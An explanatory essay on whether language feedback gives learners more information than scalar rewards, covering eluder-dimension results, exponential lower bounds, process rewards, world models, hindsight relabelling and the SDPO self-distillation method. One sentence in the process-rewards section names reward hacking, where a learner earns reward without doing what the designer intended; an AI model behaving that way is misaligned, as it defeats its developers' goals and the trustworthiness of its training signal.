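Xu and colleagues tested this on the games Battleship and Minesweeper using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. In both games, HELiX generally earned more hidden reward than the same model when it produced one hypothesis and acted on it. HELiX also did better than a version that never checked whether the hypotheses agreed. All these players received the same kind of feedback, so the games only compare ways of using comments. They don't test whether comments are better than scores, and the larger claim about language and reward depends on the mathematics.

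### Can extra feedback make learning harder?

A comment could bury the useful part in irrelevant detail. Xu and colleagues prove that in one broad class of problems this does not increase their measure of difficulty. They call feedback discriminative if, whenever two hypotheses disagree about an action's reward, the comment on that action also tends to count against the wrong one. In symbols, when η is true and η′ is any other hypothesis,

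|r_η(a) − r_η′(a)|² ≤ C · ( E[ℓ(a, o, η′)] − ℓ_min(a) )

for some constant C. If this holds, and we multiply the loss by C, the transfer eluder dimension is no larger than the ordinary eluder dimension for learning from reward.

The feedback "4/5, and it needs more cherries" is discriminative because it includes the score, so the baker could ignore the rest and learn from the score as before. "It needs more cherries" may not be, since the judge might say it about both a cake she would give 2 and one she would give 4. Xu and colleagues also class expert demonstrations and comparisons between two options as not discriminative. The guarantee does not cover these, but they can still be very helpful, as the last row of the combination-lock table shows.

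The result compares two measures of difficulty and assumes that the learner has a suitable verifier. It does not guarantee that a language model reading a long critique will learn at least as fast as one reading a score.

The regret bound also requires the true hypothesis to be among those the learner considers, so it gives no guarantee for a model that never generates the right explanation. The feedback must be unbiased, meaning that the true hypothesis fits it at least as well on average as any other. Occasional errors are harmless if they cancel out, but a systematic error of size Δ in the verifier's loss adds a term of order √Δ per round, which more rounds do not remove. With Δ = 0.01, this term is of order 0.1 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. How often real critics and models make such errors has to be measured.

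A large transfer eluder dimension also doesn't prove that a problem is hard. Suppose the feedback immediately names the best action but reveals nothing about the rewards for the others. Those rewards can stay uncertain forever, so the dimension can be infinite, even though the learner needs only one piece of feedback. HELiX handles this case because it stops exploring once every hypothesis recommends the same action. Xu and colleagues leave open how to turn their measure into a lower bound on the number of attempts any learner needs. The figure of 100,000 for the combination lock doesn't depend on such a bound, because counting the possibilities directly gives a number of the same order of magnitude.

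### One rewarded leaf in a million

Stanford AI Lab makes a stronger theoretical claim in a footnote to its post. It says there is an exponential gap between reinforcement learning and imitation learning, in which the learner watches an expert, "even in settings where value functions are perfectly representable", and cites Du and colleagues. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) does prove an exponential gap, but under a different assumption.

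Their proofs start from a binary tree, such as a maze with 20 junctions between the entrance and any exit and a choice of left or right at each. This maze has 2²⁰ exits, or 1,048,576. One has a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0. A learner that sees only the reward must try exits until it finds the right one, which takes about half a million attempts on average. A complete map doesn't help, because it doesn't show where the reward is. A learner that watches an expert walk to the reward once only needs to copy 20 turns.

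The comparison is unsurprising in this plain form because nothing connects one exit with another. Du and colleagues ask whether a good representation removes the difficulty. A representation here is a list of d numbers, called features, that describes each situation and action. A quantity is linear in the features if it equals the sum of the features, each multiplied by a fixed weight. The hope is that the learner can find the weights from a few exits and then predict the rest.

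Their first theorem concerns action values, the total reward to expect after taking an action in a given situation. The learner may need a number of attempts that grows exponentially with H, the number of levels in the tree, even if a linear formula approximates the action values of every policy with an error of order √(H/d). The proof gives each position in the tree a feature vector almost perpendicular to all the others. A space with many dimensions has room for an enormous number of such vectors. If the weights match the vector of the rewarded position, the formula gives about 1 there and about 0 elsewhere, as it should. But the learner gets almost no information about where the reward is from visiting an empty exit.

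Another theorem in the paper, 4.3, assumes that the best policy is exactly linear. A simplified case shows why even this is not enough. Suppose the only feature is +1 for a left turn and −1 for a right turn, with one weight for each level. A positive weight means "turn left at this level" and a negative one means "turn right". One of the 1,048,576 combinations of 20 signs leads to the reward, so the formula can represent the best policy perfectly, but the learner still has to find that combination.

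The full theorem adds conditions that would make ordinary classification easy, including a clear margin between the best action and the alternative at every junction, but the number of attempts still grows exponentially with the smaller of H and d. If the learner can watch an expert, it can treat each junction as a classification example, with the expert's turn as the correct label. Earlier work showed that the number of examples then grows only polynomially, no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Du and colleagues base their comparison between reinforcement learning and imitation on theorem 4.3.

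The Stanford post therefore names the wrong assumption. Theorem 4.3 assumes that the best policy can be represented exactly, while the theorem about value functions allows some error in representing them. That error matters because Du and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Wen and Van Roy that a polynomial number of attempts is enough if the optimal action values are exactly linear and nothing is random. The maze contains no randomness, so features that made its optimal action values exactly linear would remove the exponential difficulty. Du and colleagues listed as an open question whether this also holds for systems with randomness.

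*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proves that a learner can need exponentially many queries even when the optimal action values are exactly linear and it can query a simulator about any situation. In the paper's construction, each situation offers a very large number of actions, and the last step gives a random reward. At that step, the best action is better than the others by an exponentially small amount, which the randomness hides. Without randomness, a learner could see the difference from a single observation.

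| What a linear formula represents | Attempts needed with reward alone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action values of all policies, approximately | can be exponential | Du and colleagues |
| The best policy, exactly | can be exponential | Du and colleagues |
| Optimal action values, exactly, with no randomness | polynomial | Wen and Van Roy |
| Optimal action values, exactly, with random rewards | can be exponential | Weisz and colleagues |

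The post's description of the value functions fits the result of Weisz and colleagues better than the result the post cites. Their theorem is about planning from rewards and simulated outcomes, and it does not compare this with imitation. If the optimal action values are exactly linear, the best policy is also linear, so imitation seems likely to have a similar advantage in that setting.

Even with the assumption corrected, some scalar signals are not exponentially worse than a demonstration. The maze works like a combination lock with 20 dials and two options on each. Suppose that after each failure the learner receives a number from 1 to 20 identifying its first wrong turn. The other option at that turn must be right, so the learner needs at most 21 attempts.

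The theorem also does not count the search the expert needed to learn the way. And a demonstration can omit information the learner needs. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) considers learners that see features of the situations an expert passed through but not the expert's actions. In general, such a learner cannot succeed from the recordings alone and has to interact with the environment. In the worst case, the number of interactions it needs grows at least as fast as 1/ε² as the allowed error ε shrinks.

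### Scores and directions

Feedback Descent relies on a different theoretical argument, which compares two ways of maximizing a score. One method can measure only the score at a chosen point. The other also uses the gradient, which gives the direction in which the score rises fastest and how fast it rises. For a recipe with d adjustable quantities, the gradient contains d numbers that measure how the score would change with a little more of each ingredient.

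The baker can estimate the gradient from scores alone by making one cake, then d more, each with one of the d quantities slightly increased, and comparing the scores. With 1,000 quantities, one step takes 1,001 cakes, compared with one if a judge supplies the whole gradient. That is many more cakes, but the number grows in proportion to d, not exponentially. The method also needs precise scores. If the judge rounds to a whole number out of 5, most small changes leave the score unchanged.

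Lee and colleagues claim a larger gap. They write that methods that use only scores or preferences slow down exponentially as the search space grows. Their own proofs show this for grid search, which tries evenly spaced points, and for random sampling, which keeps the best of N random points. Neither method uses earlier scores to decide where to look next.

Their test case is a smooth hill:

r(z) = r(z\*) − (μ/2) · ‖z − z\*‖²

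Here z is the list of quantities, z\* is the best recipe, ‖z − z\*‖ is the distance between them, and μ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. Suppose there are ten quantities and the acceptable region around the peak has one-tenth the radius of the search region. It then has a ten-billionth of the search region's volume, so a grid that is sure to hit it needs at least ten billion points. With N random samples and d quantities, the expected error shrinks as N^(−2/d), so reducing it tenfold when d is ten takes about 100,000 times as many samples.

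A learner that uses the scores can do much better on the same hill. If it knows the shape of the formula and the value of μ, it can find the peak exactly from 11 precise scores, one at a starting point and one after changing each quantity by a known amount. From each difference in score, it can calculate how far that quantity is from its best value. Like other policy gradient methods, GRPO also uses earlier rewards to decide what to try more often, so the exponential bounds for grid search and random sampling do not apply to it.

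The positive half of the argument concerns a learner that receives directions. Lee and colleagues represent the text being improved as a point z in a continuous space and assume that each critique produces a direction v for the next edit. On average, v must equal α times the true gradient, for some positive α. The noise in v may be large, but its variance can't exceed σ² times the squared length of the gradient. The hill must be smooth, with L limiting how quickly its slope can change. It must also satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition,

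½ ‖∇r(z)‖² ≥ μ · ( r(z\*) − r(z) )

which says that the ground is steep wherever the score is far below the best possible. This excludes plateaus and lesser peaks on which a climber could get stuck. With a suitable step size, each edit then multiplies the expected distance from the best score by at most

1 − μα² / ( L(α² + σ²) )

The formula does not contain d. If L/μ = 10, α = 1 and σ = 1, the factor is 0.95, so 90 edits reduce the shortfall to about 1% of its initial size, whether the recipe has ten quantities or ten million. Without noise, the factor would be 0.9 and 44 edits would be enough.

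The saving depends on how much of the gradient a critique contains. Lee and colleagues also analyze the case where each query reveals the slope for one randomly chosen quantity. This is equivalent to σ² = d − 1, and the number of queries then grows in proportion to d. With 1,000 quantities and L/μ = 10 as before, the factor is 0.9999, and reaching 1% takes about 46,000 queries. On this account, if a judge comments on one random ingredient per cake, the number of cakes the baker needs grows in proportion to the number of ingredients, as it does with precise scores.

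The theorems depend mainly on the assumption about v. Following critiques works if they point uphill on average, but a sceptic would question whether they do. A judge who always asks for more cherries, even when there are already too many, violates the assumption however detailed her comments are. Text is also discrete, so a small edit can break a program, and a better version may require a complete rewrite that looks worse until it is finished. Lee and colleagues present the theorems as motivation for their experiments with text, not as guarantees about them.

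The random-ingredient calculation underestimates how much a good judge can help, because she doesn't choose which ingredients to mention at random. If three of the 1,000 quantities account for nearly all of a cake's shortcomings, she can name those three. The baker's work then depends mainly on how many quantities need changing, and much less on the total number. A baker who received only scores and had no idea where to look would have to vary the ingredients and compare many cakes to find the same three.

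## What step-by-step rewards, world models and relabelled goals add

A baker can learn more from each cake without reading any criticism. The judge could score every stage of the baking, which is like giving process rewards. The baker could also record what the oven does at each setting, which is like building a world model, or notice that a failed sponge would have made a good biscuit, which is like hindsight relabelling. None of these reinforcement learning methods requires a learner that can read, so they help establish how much of the field the Stanford objection covers.

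### A number for every step

A process reward is a scalar reward for each step of a rollout. If a checker marks each of 100 steps right or wrong, its marks can carry up to 100 bits, compared with one bit for a single mark on the outcome. On this view, the limit on information comes from rewarding only outcomes, and designers can raise it by scoring more often. Stanford AI Lab objects that such scores still leave out what the mistake was and are hard to design well. They can also lead to reward hacking, in which a learner earns the reward without doing what the designer wanted.

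Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, takes a position between these two, arguing that process reward models, which score individual steps, recover some of the feedback that a pass/fail result leaves out. This feedback mostly shows where an attempt failed, not why.

How much this helps depends on the number of options at each step, because a right-or-wrong mark carries little information when success is unlikely. If a step has two equally likely options and one is right, a mark carries as much information as a correction. With 1,000 equally likely options and one right answer per step, 100 independent marks carry only about 1.1 bits out of a possible 100, while 100 corrections carry about 1,000 bits. Marks are usually more informative for a trained model, because it gives most of the probability to a few options. If it chooses correctly 80% of the time, each mark carries 0.72 bits.

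### When totals are enough

Scoring steps takes a lot of labour if people have to do it, so it matters whether a learner could work out the step scores from the totals. Suppose a café's bills list what each customer ordered but give only the total price. Coffee and cake cost 7, coffee and a sandwich cost 9, and tea and cake cost 6. A sandwich therefore costs 2 more than cake, and tea costs 1 less than coffee. Tea and a sandwich must cost 8, even if nobody has ordered them together.

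The bills don't determine the price of any single item, because every drink could cost 1 more and every dish 1 less without changing any total. But someone who only wants to predict totals doesn't need the individual prices.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, apply this idea to offline reinforcement learning, in which the learner has only a fixed collection of rollouts. With process rewards, the collection includes a reward for every step, while with outcome rewards it includes only the sum for each rollout. Their method splits the outcome data in half. It uses the first half to choose, from a set of candidate reward functions, the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals. It then uses that function to fill in the missing step rewards in the second half, and runs an ordinary algorithm designed for process rewards on the result.

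The new policy may behave differently from the one that produced the data and reach situations where the estimated rewards are wrong. Coverage measures this risk. State-action coverage compares how often the two policies take each action in each situation and uses the largest ratio. Trajectory coverage makes the same comparison for whole rollouts.

The state-action ratio and the trajectory ratio can differ enormously. Suppose a rollout consists of 20 choices between left and right, and the state depends only on how many choices the learner has made. The old policy chose at random, and the new one always goes left. At each step, the new policy goes left twice as often as the old one, so the state-action ratio is 2. But it produces the all-left rollout every time, while the old policy produced it once in 1,048,576 attempts on average, so the trajectory ratio is 1,048,576.

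The conventional view was that outcome rewards need trajectory coverage, because the learner sees only totals for whole rollouts. Jia and colleagues prove that state-action coverage is enough. The error in a policy's estimated average reward is at most of order

H^(3/2) · √( C · log(M/δ) / n )

Here H is the number of steps, C is the state-action ratio, M is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and n is the number of rollouts. For a given accuracy, n grows in proportion to C and H³. If nothing else changes, doubling the length of the task multiplies the number of rollouts by eight, which is a large increase but far from exponential growth. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap in performance between outcome and process rewards probably comes from the algorithms, not from a statistical limit.

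The proof has to deal with errors that cancel. The fit ensures that the errors in the estimated step rewards sum to nearly zero within most rollouts in the data, but they could still be large individually. For instance, they could total +3 in the first half of one rollout and −3 in the second, and the reverse in another rollout. A new policy might then combine the first half of the first rollout with the second half of the other, for a total error of 6.

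This cannot happen at junctions that the old policy visited often. Suppose two common routes to a junction have errors of +3 and −3. The route taken to the junction doesn't affect what happens afterwards, so the same continuations follow both routes. If a continuation has an error of e, the totals are e + 3 and e − 3, which cannot both be close to zero. All common routes to the junction must therefore have nearly the same error, and all common continuations must have nearly the opposite error.

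A policy that stays among well-visited junctions therefore has a small total error, however it combines their routes. It may also reach junctions that the old policy rarely visited, but at most C times as often as the old policy did. The error depends on how much the policies differ at individual situations, not over whole rollouts.

The theorem needs the true reward function to be among the candidates. Its basic form also needs data that cover every policy the learner might choose. A more cautious version, for certain algorithms that model the environment, needs data that cover only the best policy.

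Language models pose a more serious problem. Their state is the whole text so far, so two rollouts that differ by one word never reach the same state again, and the proof has nothing to recombine. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing a method that trains language models on preferences, that state-action coverage at the token level essentially reduces to trajectory coverage. Their theorem therefore gives little reassurance about the language-model training that Stanford AI Lab criticises.

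The theorem also treats process rewards as parts of the outcome reward. If the only reward for a mathematics problem is 1 for a correct final answer, every earlier step has a reward of 0, and process data would add nothing to outcome data. A teacher who marks line 3 as wrong does add information, because a solution can contain a wrong line and still end with the right answer.

### When a total hides its parts

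*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies the online case, where the learner also has to decide what to try next. The algorithm estimates the reward function and the value function together. It looks for a pair that predicts a high reward and fits the totals observed so far, then acts on that prediction. To separate the effects of different steps, it follows the new policy for one step, then two, and so on up to all H steps, and uses a fixed reference policy for any steps left in each rollout.

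The number of rollouts this takes is of order C·d·H³/ε², ignoring logarithms, where d measures the complexity of the candidate functions, ε is the allowed error, and C is the coverability, which is small if one fixed mixture of situations and actions covers every policy reasonably well. This number is about H times the guarantee for a comparable algorithm with process rewards. Chen and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for a learner that sees only which of two rollouts an evaluator prefers, assuming a standard model of how preferences depend on reward.

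The algorithm estimates both functions together. This is important because a learner that first fits a reward model and then explores using that model can get stuck in a region where its own rollouts never reveal the model's mistakes, and in the worst case no number of rollouts is enough.

When coverability is poor, process rewards can be exponentially better. In a simplified example, a learner chooses a direction in a space with 100 dimensions, where one hidden direction is best. Let x be the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they are at right angles. The first step gives a reward of x. The second gives 0.5 − x if x is below 0.5, and nothing otherwise. The total is therefore x if x is above 0.5, and 0.5 otherwise.

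A learner that sees both payments can find the best direction in 100 attempts by trying each dimension in turn, since each attempt reveals one coordinate. A learner that sees only the total gets 0.5 from almost every attempt, because only about one direction in 20 million lies within 60 degrees of the best one. Each of those attempts rules out only about a twenty-millionth of the possible directions.

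Chen and colleagues prove a gap of this kind for problems with only two steps, even if the learner knows how each action leads to the next situation. With d dimensions, about d²/ε² rollouts are enough with process rewards. With outcome rewards, reliably getting within 0.1 of the best policy takes at least on the order of e^(cd) rollouts, where c is a fixed positive number. This is compatible with their positive result because a space with, for example, 100 dimensions contains so many unrelated directions that no single mixture of actions covers them all.

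It is unclear whether training a language model is more like the café example or the hidden-direction example. Token-level coverage is poor, so the positive results don't settle the question. But the negative result relies on rewards that cancel almost everywhere, and ordinary mathematics problems don't obviously have this structure.

### What value functions add

A value function can turn outcome rewards into step rewards, as the critic did in the pole-balancing program. Suppose a model completes a half-written solution eight times and succeeds six times. After it adds one more line, only two of eight completions succeed. The line has lowered the estimated chance of success from 0.75 to 0.25. Its advantage is therefore about −0.5, which identifies it as a bad line without anyone having to read the solution.

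Jia and colleagues prove that advantages are safe to use as step rewards. If μ is the policy that completes the solutions, the advantages of any other policy's steps add up, on average, to

J(π) − J(μ)

where J(π) is the average reward of the new policy and J(μ) that of the old one. J(μ) is constant, so the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest reward.

The same is not true of action values, which some developers have used as step rewards. An action value is the expected reward after an action if the policy μ makes all later choices. Suppose a baker can choose a safe recipe that scores 0.6, or an ambitious one that scores 1 if finished well and 0 otherwise. Under μ, the baker chooses the safe recipe and would finish the ambitious one badly.

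| Choice | True score | Sum of action values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe recipe | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Ambitious recipe, finished badly | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | −0.6 + 0 = −0.6 |
| Ambitious recipe, finished well | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | −0.6 + 1 = 0.4 |

The action values favour the safe recipe because they count its 0.6 twice, once when the baker chooses it and again when the baker finishes it. The advantages rank the choices correctly because each sum equals the true score minus 0.6, the score of μ.

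These step rewards require more attempts, but the evaluator provides no more information about each one. Sampling eight completions after each of 20 lines produces 160 partial rollouts, each graded right or wrong. Stanford AI Lab is therefore correct that value functions help assign credit without adding to the information the evaluator provides.

They can still learn more from the same attempts. Suppose one traveller goes from home via the station to the wrong museum and earns 0, while another goes from school via the station to the right museum and earns 1. A learner with a value function can work out that the station is a good place to be, so going there from home was a good step. A policy gradient based on outcomes gives that step no credit, because the attempt failed. This again depends on different attempts passing through the same situation. A neural network can also generalise between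 similar texts, but the benefit then depends on how well it generalises.

### Learning how the world responds

Value functions predict only future reward, whereas a world model predicts the next situation from the current one and an action. Every step is therefore a training example for the world model, even in a rollout that earns no reward. Methods that learn such a model and use it to plan are called model-based, and the rest are called model-free.

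Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, prove that the difference can be exponential. In their definition, a model-free learner has access to a situation only through the numbers that its candidate value functions or policies assign to the actions there. The definition covers many familiar algorithms, including Q-learning and policy gradients.

Their example resembles the maze with one rewarded exit. The learner chooses −1 or +1 at each step, and only one sequence of choices earns a reward. Until the end, the situation records the choices so far. The final situation copies this record but replaces every wrong choice with a 2. The reward is 1 if the final situation contains no 2, and 0 otherwise.

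Suppose the correct series is −1, +1, +1, −1 and the learner tries +1 four times. The final situation is 2, +1, +1, 2 and the reward is 0. A learner that models how the environment works can infer that its first and last choices were wrong and succeed on the second attempt, even if the series has 20 or 200 choices.

A model-free learner's candidate value functions all assign 0 to any final situation that contains a 2. The learner therefore cannot distinguish 2, +1, +1, 2 from 2, 2, 2, 2, and learns only that the series was wrong. With 20 choices, it has to search through about a million possible series. Sun and colleagues prove that any model-free learner needs exponentially many rollouts in this family of environments if its only candidates are the best value functions and policies for the family.

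Like a list of failed tests, the final situation provides information without anyone having to write a comment. That information was already in the rollout, but the learner had no way to use it. An ordinary policy gradient has the same limitation because the policy takes no action after the final observation, so that observation affects the update only through the reward.

For less transparent environments, Sun and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps a set of candidate models. It picks the model that predicts the highest reward and follows that model's best policy. If the policy earns about as much as predicted, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it finds a step where the prediction went wrong, collects more data there, and discards the models that do not fit. The number of rollouts it uses grows only polynomially in environments where each part of the situation depends on a few known parts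 of the previous one. HELiX does much the same with written comments.

The comparison favours the model-based learner by assuming that its candidate models include the true environment. This can be a much stronger assumption than having the right value function among the candidates. A world model may also use its capacity on details that don't matter, such as the advertisements on a web page where an agent is booking a train.

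Sun and colleagues also show how to remove the gap without planning from a model. They add artificial reward functions to the learner's set, each of which tests one entry in the final situation, such as whether the first entry is anything other than 2. With 20 choices there are 60 of these functions. Their values reveal the whole final situation, and the learner then needs only a constant number of attempts. The original learner had difficulty because none of its numbers depended on which choice was wrong. Using scalars was not the cause, since the extra predictions are all scalars too.

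### Failures that succeed at something else

Hindsight Experience Replay, which Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses the final situation in another way. In their example, the learner is given a row of bits, each 0 or 1, and a target pattern, and can flip one bit at a time. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the row matches the target.

Forty bits can form about 1.1 trillion patterns. An attempt with 40 flips passes through at most 41 of them, so its chance of hitting a random target is at most about one in 27 billion. In practice the learner receives −1 at every step, so the rewards give it no reason to prefer one flip to another.

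Suppose a row of five bits starts at 00000 and the target is 11010. The learner flips the first and third bits and ends at 10100, so it fails. The same flips would have succeeded if the target had been 10100, so the method stores a second copy of the attempt with that target and the matching reward. Because the policy receives the target as an input, it can learn from such copies to flip the bits that differ from the target, and can then apply this rule to 11010.

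The relabelled reward is accurate, and no evaluator has to supply it, because the learner can check for itself whether a row matches a pattern. The main limitation is that the learner has to recognise which goal it reached, and reaching that goal has to teach it something about the intended one. A program that sorts numbers in ascending order when the task was descending order correctly solves a closely related task, but a proof with an invalid step may not prove anything.

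*Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) uses the score itself as the goal, so the algorithm can learn from a failed attempt without knowing which other goal it would have met. For example, a baker whose cake scored 2 out of 5 has still shown how to bake a cake that scores 2. The policy takes a target score as an input. After each rollout, the algorithm labels every step with the reward that followed it, and trains the policy to reproduce those actions when given that score as its target.

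The algorithm then raises the targets. In theory, it multiplies the frequency of each score Z by e^(Z/β), where a smaller β favours high scores more strongly. If scores of 1, 2 and 3 have been equally common and β is 1, the new targets are 3 about 67% of the time, 2 about 24% and 1 about 9%. A version that uses advantages instead of total rewards worked better. Kumar and colleagues report that some variants performed well, but that their approach still fell significantly short of the best reinforcement learning algorithms of the time.

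Relabelling failed attempts with the goals they reached can teach a policy much more than relabelling them with the rewards they earned. If every attempt has scored 0, a reward-conditioned policy has learned only how to score 0, and asking it for a 1 takes it outside its training data. Goal relabelling can still make progress from the same attempts because they ended in different places.

### Consequences as training data

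*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) applies a similar idea to language agents, which use tools or websites to carry out tasks. Developers often train these agents to imitate expert demonstrations, which don't show what would have happened after a different click. In this paper, the agent takes its own actions and learns from the situations that result, without any reward.

The two methods tested were implicit world modelling and self-reflection. Implicit world modelling trains the agent to predict the situation that follows an action. The agent makes these predictions with the same weights it uses to act, so it doesn't need a separate simulator to plan with. In self-reflection, the agent compares its own actions with the expert's, based on what each led to, and trains on the written reasoning.

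Both methods used the same number of training steps as imitation in each environment, and the researchers report improvements over imitation in all settings and across model sizes. In one setting, the agents misused tools less and ordered their actions better. Self-reflection often helped more when the agent's errors were logical ones. The methods also improved results in the environments where the agent's observations and choices were hardest to handle.

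Both methods trained for the same number of steps but not on the same amount of experience, because the agent had to carry out extra actions to collect these results, while imitation used only the demonstrations. The main comparison is also with imitation, not reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that consequences can replace rewards. An agent that can predict every page of a shop's website still needs some indication of which purchase the customer wants, and here the expert demonstrations provided it.

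### What eight failures leave behind

GRPO could learn nothing from the eight failed programs, even though each had a different bug. They are a good test of which algorithms discard everything in their experience except the reward.

| Method | What it can learn from the eight programs |
|---|---|
| GRPO | Nothing |
| Reward-conditioned policy | How to earn 0 |
| Value function trained on earlier problems | Where the chance of success fell |
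| Process rewards | Which steps were wrong |
| World model | What each action led to, including the errors |
| Goal relabelling | Solutions to other tasks, if the programs solve any |

The Stanford claim that reinforcement learning throws away most of the available information is accurate for GRPO and other policy-gradient methods that use only outcome rewards, but it is too broad for reinforcement learning as a whole. World models and goal relabelling learn from what happened during an attempt, and researchers developed both without written feedback.

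These methods recover information that the environment reveals, but they help much less with information that only the evaluator has. A baker with a perfect model of the oven can predict how a cake will turn out, but won't know that the judge wants more cherries.

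## Turning written feedback into weight updates

The judge's remark about the cherries can lead to a weight update because reading a comment changes a language model's predictions. The differences between its predictions before and after reading the comment are numbers that a training algorithm can use.

This approach extends on-policy distillation, which Zhu and colleagues used with their small adapters. The student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for every next token, so the student gets guidance in the situations its own mistakes lead to. Developers already use this method to train small models and to merge several specialist models into one, according to work cited in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026), including reports from the Qwen and Kimi teams. In those cases the teacher is a separate model that is better at the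 task, which a developer training the strongest model available doesn't have.

Hübotter and colleagues proposed Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) to fill this gap. Its teacher, which they call the self-teacher, is the same model given the feedback as input.

### Scoring the same answer twice

SDPO repeats four steps:

1. The model samples several answers to a question, as in GRPO.
2. The environment grades or runs each answer and returns feedback, such as an error message.
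3. The program writes a second prompt for each answer. It contains the question and, if any answer in the group succeeded, that answer as a correct solution. If none did, it contains the error output instead. The model then computes how likely each token of its original answer would have been under this prompt, without writing a new answer.
4. Training moves the model's probabilities under the plain question towards its probabilities under the second prompt.

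The third step costs little, because a model can score existing text much faster than it can write new text. The loss that training reduces is

L = Σₜ KL( π(· | q, o_<t) ‖ π(· | q, f, o_<t) )

Here q is the question, f is the feedback and o_<t is the part of the answer before token t. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. Training treats the second set as fixed, because otherwise it could also reduce the loss by making the model ignore the feedback.

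Hübotter and colleagues show that reducing this loss is a form of policy gradient with a different advantage. For a possible token v at position t, the advantage is

Aₜ(v) = log [ π(v | q, f, o_<t) / π(v | q, o_<t) ]

In SDPO, a token's advantage is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely, negative if less likely, and zero if the feedback makes no difference. GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in an answer, and only to tokens the model wrote. SDPO also assigns advantages to tokens the model could have written instead.

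In an example from the paper, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, is asked for a short Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It answers with `list(range(1, n + 1))`. The feedback is "Don't include n." Python's `range` stops just before its second number, so the corrected version is `range(1, n)`. When the model scores its original answer again, most of the probabilities barely change, and the large changes occur where the answer sets the end of the range.

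Suppose that after `range(1, n` the model originally gave the plus sign a probability of 0.90 and the closing bracket 0.08, and that once it sees the feedback, these become 0.10 and 0.88. The advantage of the plus sign is log(0.10/0.90) ≈ −2.2, and that of the bracket is log(0.88/0.08) ≈ +2.4. The update discourages the mistaken plus sign and encourages the correct bracket at that position, even though nobody wrote out the correct function. If two of eight answers had succeeded, GRPO would have given every token in this answer an advantage of −0.25, including the function's name.

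In practice SDPO keeps the 100 most likely tokens at each position and groups the rest together, so a 500-token answer gets 50,500 advantages. These make it possible to apply the feedback in the right place, but like the billions of numbers in a gradient, they add no information about the task beyond what the feedback contains, which may be three words.

### Code, science and single hard problems

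Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest questions. The environment returned error messages and the tests that failed. Over 80 training steps, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO needed a quarter as many generated answers to reach GRPO's final accuracy.

On four science subjects and a tool-use task where the environment returned only a score, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. The difference varied a good deal across subjects. On chemistry, a second model, Olmo3-7B-Instruct, reached 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO, while on biology GRPO did better with both models. Part of the gap came from tuning. When the researchers chose the best settings separately for each model and subject, GRPO's result for Olmo on chemistry rose to 67.7%, and the average gap across all tasks shrank to about 2.7 points.

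In another experiment, the model had to solve one difficult question at a time and could keep training on its failed attempts. GRPO can't learn from a question until an attempt succeeds, but SDPO can learn from the error messages. On nine very hard questions, SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to reach a 22% chance of having found a solution. After 2,750 attempts, SDPO had found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a continuing conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt.

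The threefold reduction in attempts applies to one point on the curve. Counting each failure as 2,750 attempts, SDPO needed an average of 1,739 attempts on the very hard questions, while repeated sampling needed 2,180, about 1.2 times as many. Repeated sampling was faster on four of the nine questions. SDPO solved one question that neither of the other methods solved, first succeeding after 321 attempts. On most of the hard questions, the model couldn't write a correct solution even when it could see the feedback, so it improved through many partial corrections rather than by copying a finished answer.

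### Better information or finer credit

SDPO differs from GRPO in what it learns from and in how finely it assigns credit. Hübotter and colleagues separated the two with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method at a time. They compared three versions of SDPO. The full version gives an advantage to each of the 100 most likely tokens at every position. The second uses only the most likely token at each position. The third averages the advantages over the whole answer and applies that average to every token, so its credit assignment is as coarse as GRPO's.

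Suppose one token in a 20-token answer has an advantage of −2.2 and the others have 0. The third version gives all 20 tokens the average, −0.11. This value no longer shows where the mistake is, but it still reflects how strongly the feedback counts against the answer.

The full version did best, followed by the single-token version and then the averaged version, but even the averaged version clearly beat GRPO. Finer credit therefore helps, and so does better information, even when the credit is coarse. The second finding matters for the Stanford argument because the averaged version trains on one number per answer, which is a scalar. The trained model evidently learned more from a number that a model derived from an error message than from the tests' 0 or 1. Most of the information loss in this experiment therefore came from reducing the evaluator's findings to a pass or a fail, which happened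 before the update.

The averaged version's advantage may also come from hard questions where every answer in a group fails. GRPO makes no update in that case, while every version of SDPO still can. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from these extra updates and how much from more informative numbers.

A further experiment varied what the self-teacher saw. "Own solution" means a successful answer from the same group.

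| Feedback in the second prompt | Self-teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| Own solution | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Error output and own solution | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the original attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

In these runs of up to 60 steps, error output added 5.7 points to what the model learned from its own solutions. It added almost nothing to the self-teacher's initial accuracy, so a model's accuracy with the feedback in view is a poor guide to how much it can learn from that feedback. Error output complements the model's own solutions because it is available on questions the model has never solved. Learning from its own solutions requires a checker that identifies successes but no written feedback, so much of SDPO's gain came from making better use of scalar rewards.

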